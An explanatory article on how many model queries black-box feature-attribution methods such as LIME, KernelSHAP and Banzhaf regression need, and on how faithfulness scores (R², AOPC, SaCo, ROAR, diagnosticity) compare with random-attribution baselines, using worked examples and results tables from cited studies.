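# How many model queries feature-attribution methods need before their faithfulness beats chance

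## What does a black-box attribution method do with its model queries?

Feature-attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They split the input into parts, called features, and give each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The features may be the words of a film review, the sentences of a contract or the columns of a loan application. An input with n features gets n numbers, and this list is the attribution.

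How a method computes its attribution scores depends on what its user can access. A user with the model's weights can trace the output back through the network, but one who reaches the model through a company's paid interface sees only its inputs and outputs. In that case, the method has to hide some of the features, send the altered input, and record what happens to the output. Each such evaluation is a model query, and the number of queries a method may make for one input is its query budget, m. If the budget is too small, the scores may describe the model no better than chance.

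### Masks and the value function

A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to remove, so n features have 2^n possible masks. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) illustrate *SPEX*, a method for explaining large language models, with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and therefore 64 masks. They also explain a model's description of a photograph by dividing the picture into a 6 by 8 grid, which has 48 cells and about 280 trillion masks.

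Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something. Kang and colleagues replace a removed word with a placeholder token for unknown words, and they blur a removed cell of the photograph. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes 26 existing methods as variations on removal, lists many other conventions, including zeros, grey pixels, content from a generative model, and values drawn from the rest of the data set. Drawing values from the data set is common for tables, but the output for one mask is then an average over many draws, which can take several queries to estimate.

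The stand-in also affects the attributions, even when the model and prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. The two features share the credit equally when the reference input is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference input is (1, 0).

Once the masks are chosen, the method needs a value function, f(S), which is the number it reads from the model when only the features in the set S remain. For a classifier, this is usually the logit of one class, the raw score before conversion to a probability. A model that writes text has no such score, so the usual solution is to take its answer to the full input and measure how probable that answer is under each masked input. Kang and colleagues do this with log-perplexity, the average log-probability per token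 with its sign reversed. For a true-or-false question to GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, they used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

All of this assumes an interface that returns probabilities. If it returns only text, the method has to compare one generated answer with another, and *RoPE-LIME* (2026) warns that a small change to the input can lead the model to generate very different text. The value function then includes noise unrelated to the removed feature.

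### Why queries are the scarce resource

Computing attributions from the model's outputs takes little time compared with querying the model, so the number of queries roughly determines the total running time. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) give the running time of their regression method as O(Tm + mn²), where m is the number of queries, n is the number of features and T is the time for one evaluation of the value function. They expect the Tm term to dominate in most applications.

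*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) ran two standard methods with 1,000 masks per explanation and listed the price of GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens. With that many masks, explaining one answer to a 2,000-token prompt takes 1,000 calls and two million input tokens, which would cost $5 at that price, excluding output.

Researchers have used very different query budgets. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), citing latency and price, compared methods at 20, 40 and 60 queries. Kang and colleagues, who ran mostly small models on their own machines, used up to 43,008 masks for the longest inputs. The largest of these budgets is about two thousand times the smallest, and a method that does well at one end of that range may not do well at the other.

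### Four ways to spend the queries

Most attributions are based on an additive surrogate, a simple model that predicts f(S) as a constant plus the sum of the attributions of the features kept.

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summing over the features i in S

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this form to define a whole class of methods. *Explaining by Removing* later showed that several familiar methods solve the same least-squares problem, at least when nothing penalises large coefficients. They choose the φ's to minimise

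Σ w(S) × (f(S) − g(S))², summing over all masks S

and they differ in the weight w(S), which sets how much an error on each mask counts. Choosing a method is to a large extent choosing which masks to care about.

**Leave-one-out** makes n + 1 queries, one on the full input and one with each of the n features missing. A feature's attribution is the drop in output when it is removed, φᵢ = f(N) − f(N without i), where N is the set of all features. There is no sampling, so extra queries help only if the model's output is noisy. In the least-squares problem, leave-one-out gives equal weight to the full input and the n masks that lack one feature, and no weight to any other mask. It is known to underrate redundant features. If a contract states a deadline twice, deleting either sentence leaves the model's answer intact, so both sentences score zero.

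*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, which queries the model on randomly masked inputs. For each query, it picks at random how many features to keep and which ones. Each mask gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked input and the original and σ is a width, so masks near the full input count most. LIME then selects K features with a Lasso regression, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and fits the final attributions to those K by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 masks to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes. The user chooses σ, K and the distance measure, so two people running LIME on the same prediction can be solving different problems.

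**KernelSHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee, removes that freedom by aiming at a fixed target, the Shapley value. Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the joint payoff of a cooperative game among the players. With features as players, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ], summing over all sets S that lack i

where |S| is the number of features in S. Put differently: start from an empty input, add the features back one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The average change over all orders is the Shapley value of i. Lundberg and Lee proved that the least-squares problem returns exactly these numbers if the sum runs over all masks with the weight

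w(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) )

where C(n, |S|) counts the sets of that size. In practice KernelSHAP samples masks and solves the smaller problem.

The weight is largest for very small and very large sets. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full input, which makes their weights infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Shapley attributions therefore add up to f(N) − f(∅), the model's output on the full input minus its output on the empty one.

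**Banzhaf regression** gives every mask the same weight. Its target is the Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of power in voting games:

φᵢ = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [ f(S with i) − f(S) ], summing over all sets S that lack i

The Banzhaf value of feature i is the plain average, over every possible context, of what the feature adds to the model's output. One can estimate it by drawing masks with a fair coin flip for each feature, querying the model on each mask, and fitting an unweighted regression to the outputs. Liu and colleagues proved that the fit over all 2^n masks gives exactly the Banzhaf values. This is because under fair coin flips the presence of one feature is uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so each coefficient equals the mean output with the feature minus the mean output without it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, pairing each mask with its complement improved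 accuracy. Kang and colleagues use ridge regression for the fit, which shrinks the coefficients somewhat to make them more stable when data are limited.

Giving every mask equal weight favors masks that keep about half the cells. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each of the photograph's 48 cells, about 97% of masks will keep between 17 and 31 cells. The full photograph, whose description the user wanted explained, will almost never come up. Leave-one-out, by contrast, uses only the full photograph and versions of it with one cell removed.

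### Three features and no sampling error

A small example shows how much the weights matter. A model takes three features, A, B and C, and outputs 1 if all three remain and 0 otherwise. There are only eight masks, so a method can query every one.

| Features kept | Output f(S) | Leave-one-out weight | KernelSHAP weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
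| B | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B, C | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| **Attribution of each feature** | | **1** | **1/3** | **1/4** |

Leave-one-out compares the model's output on the full input, which is 1, with its output on the input without A, which is 0. The difference is 1, and it is also 1 for B and C.

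A changes the output only when it joins B and C. The Shapley formula gives the set {B, C} a weight of 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3, so A's Shapley value is 1/3. Counting orders gives the same result, because A arrives last in two of the six possible orders.

The Banzhaf value averages over the four sets that lack A: the empty set, B alone, C alone, and B with C. Adding A changes the output by 0, 0, 0 and 1, which averages to 1/4.

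LIME's attributions in this example depend on how its kernel weights the masks. Suppose LIME fits the same eight masks without the Lasso step, and each removed feature halves a mask's weight. Every feature then gets an attribution of 4/9. A narrower kernel moves this value towards 1, and a flat kernel lowers it to 1/4.

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf give three different attributions for one model and one input. Every mask has already been queried, so none of the attributions has sampling error and more queries would not bring them into agreement. They differ because the model's behaviour here is an interaction, an effect of several features together that is not the sum of their separate effects, and an additive surrogate cannot represent it. To match the outputs on the empty and one-feature masks, every φ would have to be zero, but then the surrogate would also predict 0 for the full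 input, where the model outputs 1. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and each method places it on different masks. The leave-one-out surrogate is exact on the full input and the two-feature masks but predicts −2 for the empty input. KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact on the empty and full inputs but predicts 2/3 whenever two features remain, where the model outputs 0. The Banzhaf surrogate spreads its error across masks of different sizes and predicts 1/2 for the full input.

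A method can also give the same attributions for different models. If the model instead outputs 1 whenever at least one feature remains, leave-one-out now gives every feature 0. The Shapley and Banzhaf values stay at 1/3 and 1/4, even though the two models give different outputs on six of the eight masks.

Disagreement of this kind is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods make the same assumptions about absence, reference and perturbation. That seems right. More queries bring each method closer to its own target, but they don't make that target a better description of the model.

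### Methods that need the model's internals

Gradient methods instead compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all features at once, so the simplest methods need only one or two passes however many features there are. Integrated Gradients, the best-known refinement, adds up derivatives along a line from a reference input to the real one, usually in 20 to 300 steps according to Sarpong and Commey. These methods require a differentiable model and access to its weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that proprietary interfaces expose neither gradients nor attention weights, so gradient methods fall outside the question of how many queries a black-box explanation needs. One workaround is to explain an open model in place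 of the closed one, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when such an explanation is valid evidence about the closed model.

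## How is faithfulness scored, and what does chance mean on each score?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, whether or not people find it plausible. The true attributions of a large model are unknown, so evaluators mask parts of the input, query the model again, and compare its outputs with what the attributions imply. They can score this comparison in several ways, and each score has a different chance level, which is the result an explanation with no information would get.

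### R² faithfulness

An additive surrogate predicts an output for every mask, so an evaluator can test it like any other prediction. The test masks are ones that the method did not use to build the explanation. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(S) − g(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

where g(S) is the surrogate's prediction, f̄ is the model's mean output, and both sums run over the test masks. A surrogate that predicts every output exactly scores 1. Kang and colleagues define R² over all 2^n masks, estimate it from 10,000 random masks per input, and average the results over inputs.

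*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022), which is credited with the measure, gives an example of why one should look at so many masks. An AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results, and explains this with weights of 1, 1 and 2. The weights correctly add up to 4, but they would lead a doctor to expect 2 units for a patient who lacks the third result, when the system might well recommend 3. Zhang and colleagues proved that if a method's surrogates are simpler than the models they explain, then for some model the method must either change its surrogate from mask to mask or get some masks wrong. They call the average distance between model and surrogate the interpretation error. R² is a rescaled version that squares the errors and compares them with the variance of the model's output.

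The three-feature model that outputs 1 only when A, B and C all remain has a mean output of 1/8 over the eight masks, and the squared deviations from that mean add up to 7/8. The best additive surrogate has a constant of −1/4 and an attribution of 1/4 for each feature.

| Features kept | Number of masks | Model's output | Surrogate's prediction | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/16 |
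| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The errors add up to 1/2, so R² = 1 − (1/2)/(7/8) = 3/7, or about 0.43. No additive explanation of this model can score higher, however many queries it uses.

A surrogate that predicts f̄ for every mask and gives every feature an attribution of 0 has an R² of zero. Its explanation is uninformative. Random attributions usually score below zero, because their predictions vary between masks in ways unrelated to the model's output. If a coin flip decides whether each of the three features gets 1/4 or −1/4, and the constant is set to make the mean prediction correct, the average R² is −3/7. Tripling the attributions lowers the average to −27/7, or about −3.9. Random attributions therefore have no fixed R², because the score depends on their size.

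If we triple the best attributions, so that each feature gets 3/4, and again choose the constant that makes the mean prediction correct, the attributions still have the right signs and proportions, but their R² is −9/7, or about −1.3. That is far above the −3.9 of random attributions of the same size. So a negative R², which some established methods get, means that the surrogate predicts worse than a constant, but not necessarily that the attributions are worse than random ones.

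An R² of zero is a slightly demanding baseline at very small query budgets, because a method has to estimate f̄ from its own queries, whereas the evaluator can compute it from the test masks. If a method averages the model's outputs on m random masks and predicts that average everywhere, its expected R² is −1/m, which is −0.05 with 20 queries.

R² also depends on which masks the evaluator tests. Zhang and colleagues note that evaluators usually care about a neighbourhood of the original input, and define their error so that some masks can count more than others. In the three-feature example, the leave-one-out surrogate would score a perfect 1 if the evaluator tested only the full input and the three masks that lack one feature. The Banzhaf surrogate, the best over all eight masks, would score 5/12 on those four.

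### Correlation between predicted and actual outputs

The second family keeps the test masks and drops the demand that predictions have the right size. The evaluator computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between g(S) and f(S):

r = covariance of g(S) and f(S) / (standard deviation of g(S) × standard deviation of f(S))

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, cites 2020 work by Bhatt, Weller and Moura that correlated attributions with the change in output after random features were removed. For an additive surrogate, this is equivalent to correlating the sum of the kept attributions with the output, because the removed and kept attributions always add up to the same total.

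Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation. When r is positive, r² is the R² that the attributions would reach after the best possible shift and rescaling. In the three-feature example, leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf all give the three features equal credit, so all three methods have a correlation of √(3/7), about 0.65, although only the Banzhaf surrogate has a positive R². Whether that tie is fair depends on what the explanation is for. If every attribution is twice as large as it should be, a reader can still tell which sentences of a contract mattered most, but can't accurately predict the output without a given sentence.

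The expected correlation of random attributions is zero if they are as likely to be negative as positive. Flipping every sign in a list reverses its correlation, so the two lists cancel out. Many evaluators instead draw random attributions between 0 and 1, which leaves no negative lists to cancel the positive ones. In the three-feature model, any list of positive attributions has a correlation of at least 0.38, because the output tends to be higher when more features remain. An evaluator who uses positive random attributions therefore has to measure the score of those attributions rather than assume it is zero.

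Some correlation scores use no random test masks. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) describes one called CORR, which compares each word's attribution with the model's output when that word is missing. Leave-one-out attributions get a perfect CORR by construction, because each attribution is a constant minus that output.

### Removal scores

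Removal scores ignore the size of the attributions and use only their order. The evaluator removes the features one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and averages the fall in output:

AOPC = (1/n) × Σ [ f(N) − f(N without the top i features) ], summing over i from 1 to n

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and most other removal scores are variations on it. **Comprehensiveness** is the average fall in the output when the highest-ranked features are removed first, so a high score is good. **Sufficiency** measures how well the top features alone preserve the output. Chan and colleagues compute it by keeping only the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words and averaging the fall in probability, so a low score is good. **Deletion** is the area under the output curve as features are removed in ranked order, and **insertion** is the area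 under the curve as they are added to an empty input.

A score's name doesn't reliably show whether high or low is good. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" for a score computed by removing the least important pixels first, where low is good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses a deletion score that counts how often deletion flips the model's answer, so high is good, whereas low is good on a deletion score that tracks the probability of the original answer.

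All of these scores need a ranking of single features, which is awkward for explanations that contain interactions. Kang and colleagues avoid this by using the surrogate to find, for a given r, the r features whose joint removal changes its prediction most. They then remove those features from the real input and report the change in the model's output as a share of the original output.

A random order almost never scores zero on AOPC. If the three-feature model needs all of A, B and C, removing any one of them takes the output from 1 to 0, where it stays, so every order scores 1. If any one of the three is enough, the output falls only at the last removal, and every order scores 1/3. In both cases, no explanation can beat chance because all orders score the same.

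*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest and highest possible AOPC for four small models, each with four inputs equal to 1. The random-order scores in the table below are averages over all 24 orders of the inputs.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random order | Highest AOPC | Random order after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.1C + 0.4D | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
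| 0.1B + 0.7C + 0.2D | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.7(A or B) + 0.3(C or D) | 0.325 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.7(A and B) + 0.3(C and D) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

The first two models are linear, so their true attributions are known. A perfect explanation scores 0.75 on one and 0.90 on the other, and the scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on a single feature. The problem is worse for the last two models, which differ in how their features interact. The best possible order for the "or" model scores lower than a random order for the "and" model.

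Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by its limits:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This matters most for comparisons between models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared raw AOPC scores across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may not hold. In their own experiments with comprehensiveness on news articles, the rankings of models before and after normalization had a rank correlation of only 0.25. Normalization changed the rankings of explanation methods on the same model much less, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

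Finding the limits takes many queries. An exact search tries all n! orders of the n features. The approximate search that Edin and colleagues recommend takes about B × n² queries, where B is the number of partial orders it keeps at each step. With 100 features and B = 5, that is 50,000 queries for one input, and the news data set needed B = 1,000. They advise skipping the search when the only aim is to rank methods on one model.

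The chance level also still depends on the model after normalization. In the last column of the table, a random order scores 0.50 on the linear models, 0.33 on the "or" model and 0.67 on the "and" model. A normalized score of 0.6 would therefore be better than chance on all of these models except the "and" model, where it would be worse. Checking whether an explanation beats chance still requires running random orders on the same model and the same inputs. This takes far fewer queries than normalizing, at n per order.

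Huang and Chan tested random attributions on three classification tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The random attributions had an average deletion score of 0.23, and the best method reached 0.29. Without the random baseline, readers might compare 0.29 with zero and think the method did much better than chance.

### Retraining the model: the dispute over ROAR

Removing features can also lower the model's output simply because the altered input, such as a review with half its words missing or a photograph with grey holes, is unlike anything in the training data. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a remedy. The evaluator removes the highest-ranked features from every example in the data set, retrains the model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the model has now been trained on inputs with missing features, any loss of accuracy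 should come from the missing information. By this test, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random choice of features.

The finding is still disputed. In a 2026 AAAI paper, Cai and colleagues reproduced it but blamed the test. They trained image classifiers on three small data sets, removed 90% of the features, and retrained. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients, the three methods they tried, all did worse than random removal.

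Their explanation is based on the sign of the attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so those with strongly negative attributions stay in the picture to the end, whereas random removal doesn't favour keeping them. These features can contain much information about the right answer. For example, a patch of a bird's wing may raise the score for "kite" but raise the scores for other birds more. Once the model converts its scores to probabilities, the patch lowers the probability of "kite" and gets a negative attribution. After retraining, with everything else removed, the same patch helps the new model recognise a kite.

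Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the test by keeping the highest-ranked features, removing the rest, and retraining the model, or fine-tuning only its last layer to save time. A good explanation should lead to high accuracy. In a second test, they remove features by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, and a good explanation should lead to low accuracy. Their overall measure is the area between the two accuracy curves. A random ranking scores zero because reversing a random order gives another random order.

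| Data set and model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, SwinT | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

The point about signs is convincing. If the same attributions can go from worse than random to much better than random when the evaluator keeps the top features instead of removing them, the original result is weak evidence about the attributions. The case for the new test is weaker. Cai and colleagues count it in the test's favor that Integrated Gradients ranks first, as theory predicts, but the ROAR results had raised the question of whether that theory holds in practice. On the new test, plain gradients still score close to chance on four of the five models, and Integrated Gradients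 is hard to tell from a random ranking on SwinT, an image transformer.

A retrained model is also a different model, so if it predicts the answer from features that the original ignored, the explanation of the original may still have been correct. Users of black-box methods cannot run either version of the test when they can only query the model, because they cannot retrain it.

### SaCo, a score with chance at zero

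Wu and colleagues designed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) to give random attributions a known score.

1. Sort the pixels by attribution and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leave the others intact, and record how far the model's confidence falls.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total attribution causes at least as large a fall, add the difference between the two totals to the score. If it causes a smaller fall, subtract the difference.
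4. Divide by the sum of all the differences, so that the score lies between −1 and 1.

With ten groups this takes eleven queries, including one on the full image. Random attributions should order a pair correctly half the time, so the gains and losses cancel and the expected score is zero. Random attributions did score near zero in tests on three image data sets, but on the older removal scores they sometimes ranked above established methods. Wu and colleagues attribute this to cumulative removal. In their example image, the model's confidence had collapsed by the time the top 30% of pixels were removed under each of three explanations, one of them random, so all three got a high AOPC.

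Chance corresponds to a score of zero only if there are no ties, because step 3 counts a tie as a success. In the three-feature model that needs A, B and C, removing any one feature causes the same fall, so every pair is a tie and every explanation scores 1, including a random one. Exact ties are unlikely in a large network, but near-ties are common when no single group matters much on its own, and then small fluctuations in the output determine the score. SaCo also uses only the full image and versions with one group missing, so, like leave-one-out, it misses the effects of removing several groups together.

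Scores are not comparable across different values of K, the number of groups. On ImageNet, the best method's score fell from 0.60 with five groups to 0.37 with twenty. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, scored 0.01 with ten groups, about what random attributions would get.

### Can the scores tell real explanations from random ones?

A faithfulness score may be too weak to separate a real explanation from a random one, even when its chance level is known. To measure this, Chan and colleagues proposed explaining an input with a real method, making a second explanation by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1, and checking which explanation gets the better faithfulness score. The score's **diagnosticity** is the share of pairs in which the real explanation scores better.

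They tested six scores on 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text data sets and two classifiers. The real explanations came from LIME, leave-one-out and two gradient methods. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the averages were these:

| Score | Diagnosticity | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation as words return in order) | 73% | 87 |
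| Share of words removed before the answer flips | 68% | 39 |
| CORR | 67% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the answer | 8% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency based on these figures. But in almost a quarter of the pairs, the random explanation scored at least as well on comprehensiveness as the explanation it was paired with.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, got a much lower figure. They normalized the two scores by dividing by the effect of blanking out the whole input. Averaged over four data sets and five attribution methods, diagnosticity was 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. If chance is 0.5, random explanations seem to score better than real ones more often than not on both measures.

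That reading is probably too harsh, because the strict comparison counts a pair as a win only if the real explanation scores higher, so ties count as losses. In the table above, removing the top word seldom flips the answer, so most pairs tie, and the last score ends up at 8% without favoring random explanations. Zhao and Aletras set comprehensiveness to zero whenever removing words makes the model more confident, which can also produce ties. The two studies also used different attribution methods and shared only two data sets. A diagnosticity below 0.5 is a problem with a score, but it can arise because the score is too coarse to separate the explanations as well as because it ranks them wrongly.

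Work on language models' written explanations, which are not attributions, supports this. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested several faithfulness scores for such explanations. For one score, they replaced the model's written reasoning with dots and checked whether the answer changed. This yes-or-no score had a diagnosticity of 0.008 on a fact-checking task. When they instead measured the change in the answer's probability, the diagnosticity rose to 0.824.

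A deeper problem with diagnosticity is that it assumes real explanations are more faithful than random ones. If a method is no better than random on some input, even a perfect score would rank it higher only half the time. A figure of 77% could therefore come from a good score applied to some poor explanations or from a mediocre score applied to good ones. Zaman and Srivastava avoid the assumption by editing what a model knows, so they can tell which explanation should be faithful. None of the seven scores they tested beat 0.5 by a statistically significant margin on every model and task, and the most reliable one did so in five of eight cases. Nobody can edit a closed model's weights, but a similar check for attributions could use small models with known answers, such as the linear ones that Edin and colleagues use.

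### Random baselines on a current language model

Zhao and Aletras's own remedy was to blank out part of each word instead of removing whole words. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and their "soft" scores blank out a random share of those numbers in proportion to the word's attribution. Average diagnosticity rose to 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.462 for soft sufficiency, still about as good as a coin toss.

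In January 2026, Huang and Chan found a flaw in a later version of these scores for decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots. The attributions determine how much of the input is kept, so a method with larger attributions on average keeps more. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random attributions kept 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and DeepLIFT, a gradient-type method, kept 20. Because random attributions left more of the review for the model to use, they scored higher on soft sufficiency, at 0.132 compared with 0.087 for DeepLIFT.

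Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average equals a fixed value π. All methods then keep the same expected share of the input. They compute the scores for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. They measure the effect on the model's whole probability distribution for the next token, relative to the effect of blanking out everything. The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five data sets. Higher is better in both columns.

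| Method | Comprehensiveness, corrected | Sufficiency, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 0.420 | 0.593 |
| Attention weights | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| **Random attributions** | **0.377** | **0.510** |
| Input × Gradient | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.370 | 0.590 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 |

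Averaged across tasks, three established methods score below random attributions on comprehensiveness, but the gaps are only 0.004 to 0.011 and could be noise. On sufficiency, every method beats random attributions by a clear margin. Integrated Gradients is last on comprehensiveness but third on sufficiency. It seems to find words that are enough to preserve the output, while the words it leaves out also preserve much of it, as one would expect if the text contains the same evidence several times. On film reviews alone, random attributions beat three of the seven methods on sufficiency as well.

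All the methods in this table need the model's internals, so the results don't show how faithful LIME and KernelSHAP are. They do matter for how to score a black-box method, because the same attributions can be below chance on one score and well above it on another, for the same model and inputs. Nobody could have worked out the two chance levels, 0.377 and 0.510, in advance. Huang and Chan got them by running random attributions through the same procedure as the real ones.

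## Why do some methods score below zero even with plenty of queries?

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with older methods at large query budgets. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, which they ran as KernelSHAP, often did worse than a constant prediction. They used three data sets. The first was 160 film reviews, which DistilBERT, a small language model, classified as positive or negative. The other two were sets of 100 questions for Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features were words in the reviews and in DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA.

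All methods had the same query budget for a given input length, ranging from 16,128 for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for the longest. The table shows the average R² on 10,000 random test masks per input.

| Data set | Features | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| | 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
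| | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| | 512–1,013 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| | 64–127 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| | 256–511 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| | 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
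| | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP scores below zero in 11 of the 17 groups, while LIME and Banzhaf regression never fall below 0.29. R² has no lower limit, so one or two bad inputs can pull an average far below zero. A few outliers probably explain SHAP's −5.29 on DROP, since the neighboring scores are 0.14 and −0.23. Outliers could also affect the film reviews, where each row covers only 20 reviews, but they are a less likely explanation there because SHAP gets worse at almost every step up in length.

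Too few queries can also push a score below zero, but that can't be the main cause on the shortest HotpotQA inputs. SHAP scored −1.09 on them even though the budget was large enough for exact or nearly exact Shapley values. Inputs with 11 sentences have 2,048 possible masks and got 16,128 queries, and inputs with 14 sentences have 16,384 masks and got 21,504 queries. Only the inputs with 15 sentences in this group had more masks than queries.

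### The same surrogate with different weights

Some of the lowest scores belong to methods that also model interactions. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the Shapley regression by giving a number to each pair of features, or to each group up to some larger size. Faith-Banzhaf, from the same paper, fits a surrogate of the same form but gives every mask equal weight. On HotpotQA inputs with 8 to 15 sentences, the two compare as follows:

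| Largest group with its own number | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.63 | −19.14 |
| Triples | 0.77 | −2.33 |
| Groups of four | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Both methods can express the same interactions, so a lack of interaction terms can't explain the gap. Kang and colleagues fitted the two with different software, using ridge regression for Faith-Banzhaf, but the main difference is in the weights. Faith-Shap with pairs also scored −2.28 on 16 to 31 sentences. It scored 0.93 on short film reviews, though, so Shapley weights do not always lead to poor predictions.

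The Shapley-Taylor index with triples had the lowest score of all, −710.85, on reviews of 16 to 31 words. With pairs, it scored −0.30 on reviews of 32 to 63 words. Tsai and colleagues note that this index measures all groups below the largest size by their effect on an otherwise empty input. With triples, the values for single words and pairs therefore come from reviews with at most two words left, and the index attributes everything else to the triples. A review of 31 words has 4,495 triples, so errors in estimating them may also have lowered the score.

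### Fitting on some masks and testing on others

The Shapley regression gives most weight to masks near the empty or the full input, whereas the R² test weights all masks equally. An input with 14 sentences has 16,384 masks, of which two are the empty and the full input and 82% keep between five and nine sentences. Kang and colleagues call SHAP's decline unsurprising because Shapley values are meant to add up to the model's output rather than to predict it under random masks.

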